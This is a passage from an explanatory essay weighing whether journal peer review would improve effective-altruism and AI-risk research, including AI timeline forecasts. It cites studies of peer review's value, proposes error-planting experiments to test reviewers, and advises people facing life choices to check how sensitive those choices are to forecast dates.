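Cremer and Kemp both worked at institutes supported by the donors they wrote about. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer says that they lost friends, collaborators and mentors by writing the paper. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good.) Some of the arguments were about whether funders would stop supporting them and their institutes. This is evidence that researchers feared losing funding, but not that a donor withdrew it. Peer review wouldn't remove that fear, because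 academics who publish in journals take money from the same donors.

Cremer and Kemp also warn that acting on a speculative risk can create a new one, since governments have often used emergencies to seize powers and then kept them. Their main example is a 2019 article in the academic journal *Global Policy*, in which Bostrom considered constant worldwide surveillance as a way to stop people from using some future technology to destroy civilisation. The journal's referees could check Bostrom's reasoning, but they couldn't decide for everyone whether the surveillance would be worth it. Cremer and Kemp would put such proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

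### Evidence that journal review would help

Thorstad wants more of this work to go through journals. He says that a blog post takes him about four hours and nobody vets it, while an academic paper takes about four months and specialists examine it closely. He also cites evidence that peer review works. Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that medical research projects with better review scores later produced more publications and citations. David Card and Stefano DellaVigna found that papers with stronger referee recommendations at four economics journals later received more citations. In a survey by Mark Ware, 89% of researchers said that review had improved their last published paper.

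These studies suggest that referees can recognise work that other academics will use and that authors value their advice, but they don't show that referees make forecasts more accurate. A forecast can be widely cited and still be wrong, and authors may not know about mistakes their referees missed. In the *BMJ* experiment, referees missed more than two-thirds of the planted errors.

A similar experiment would work for timeline models. Researchers could plant errors in several models whose code is public, randomly assign each model to journal referees, the usual readers of a draft, or volunteers like titotal, and count the errors each group found. They could also send a random half of a batch of forecasts to referees before publication and compare the accuracy of the two halves some years later. Nobody seems to have done either experiment with AI forecasts.

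Comparing a preprint with the published version is easier, but the differences are harder to interpret. For example, METR had narrowed the title of its paper on long tasks to software by the time NeurIPS accepted it, but it could have done so without prompting from a reviewer.

People inside the field also disagree about this. *Against EA community received wisdom on practical sociological questions*, by a doctoral student in AI safety, argues that the community misjudges how much peer review helps in finding the truth. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who left academia escaped its drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

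Someone choosing a law school this year has to decide before those experiments are done or a journal reviews the latest forecast. They can check whether they would make the same choice if the forecast date were two years earlier or later, a shift roughly the size of the correction to the *AI 2027* model.
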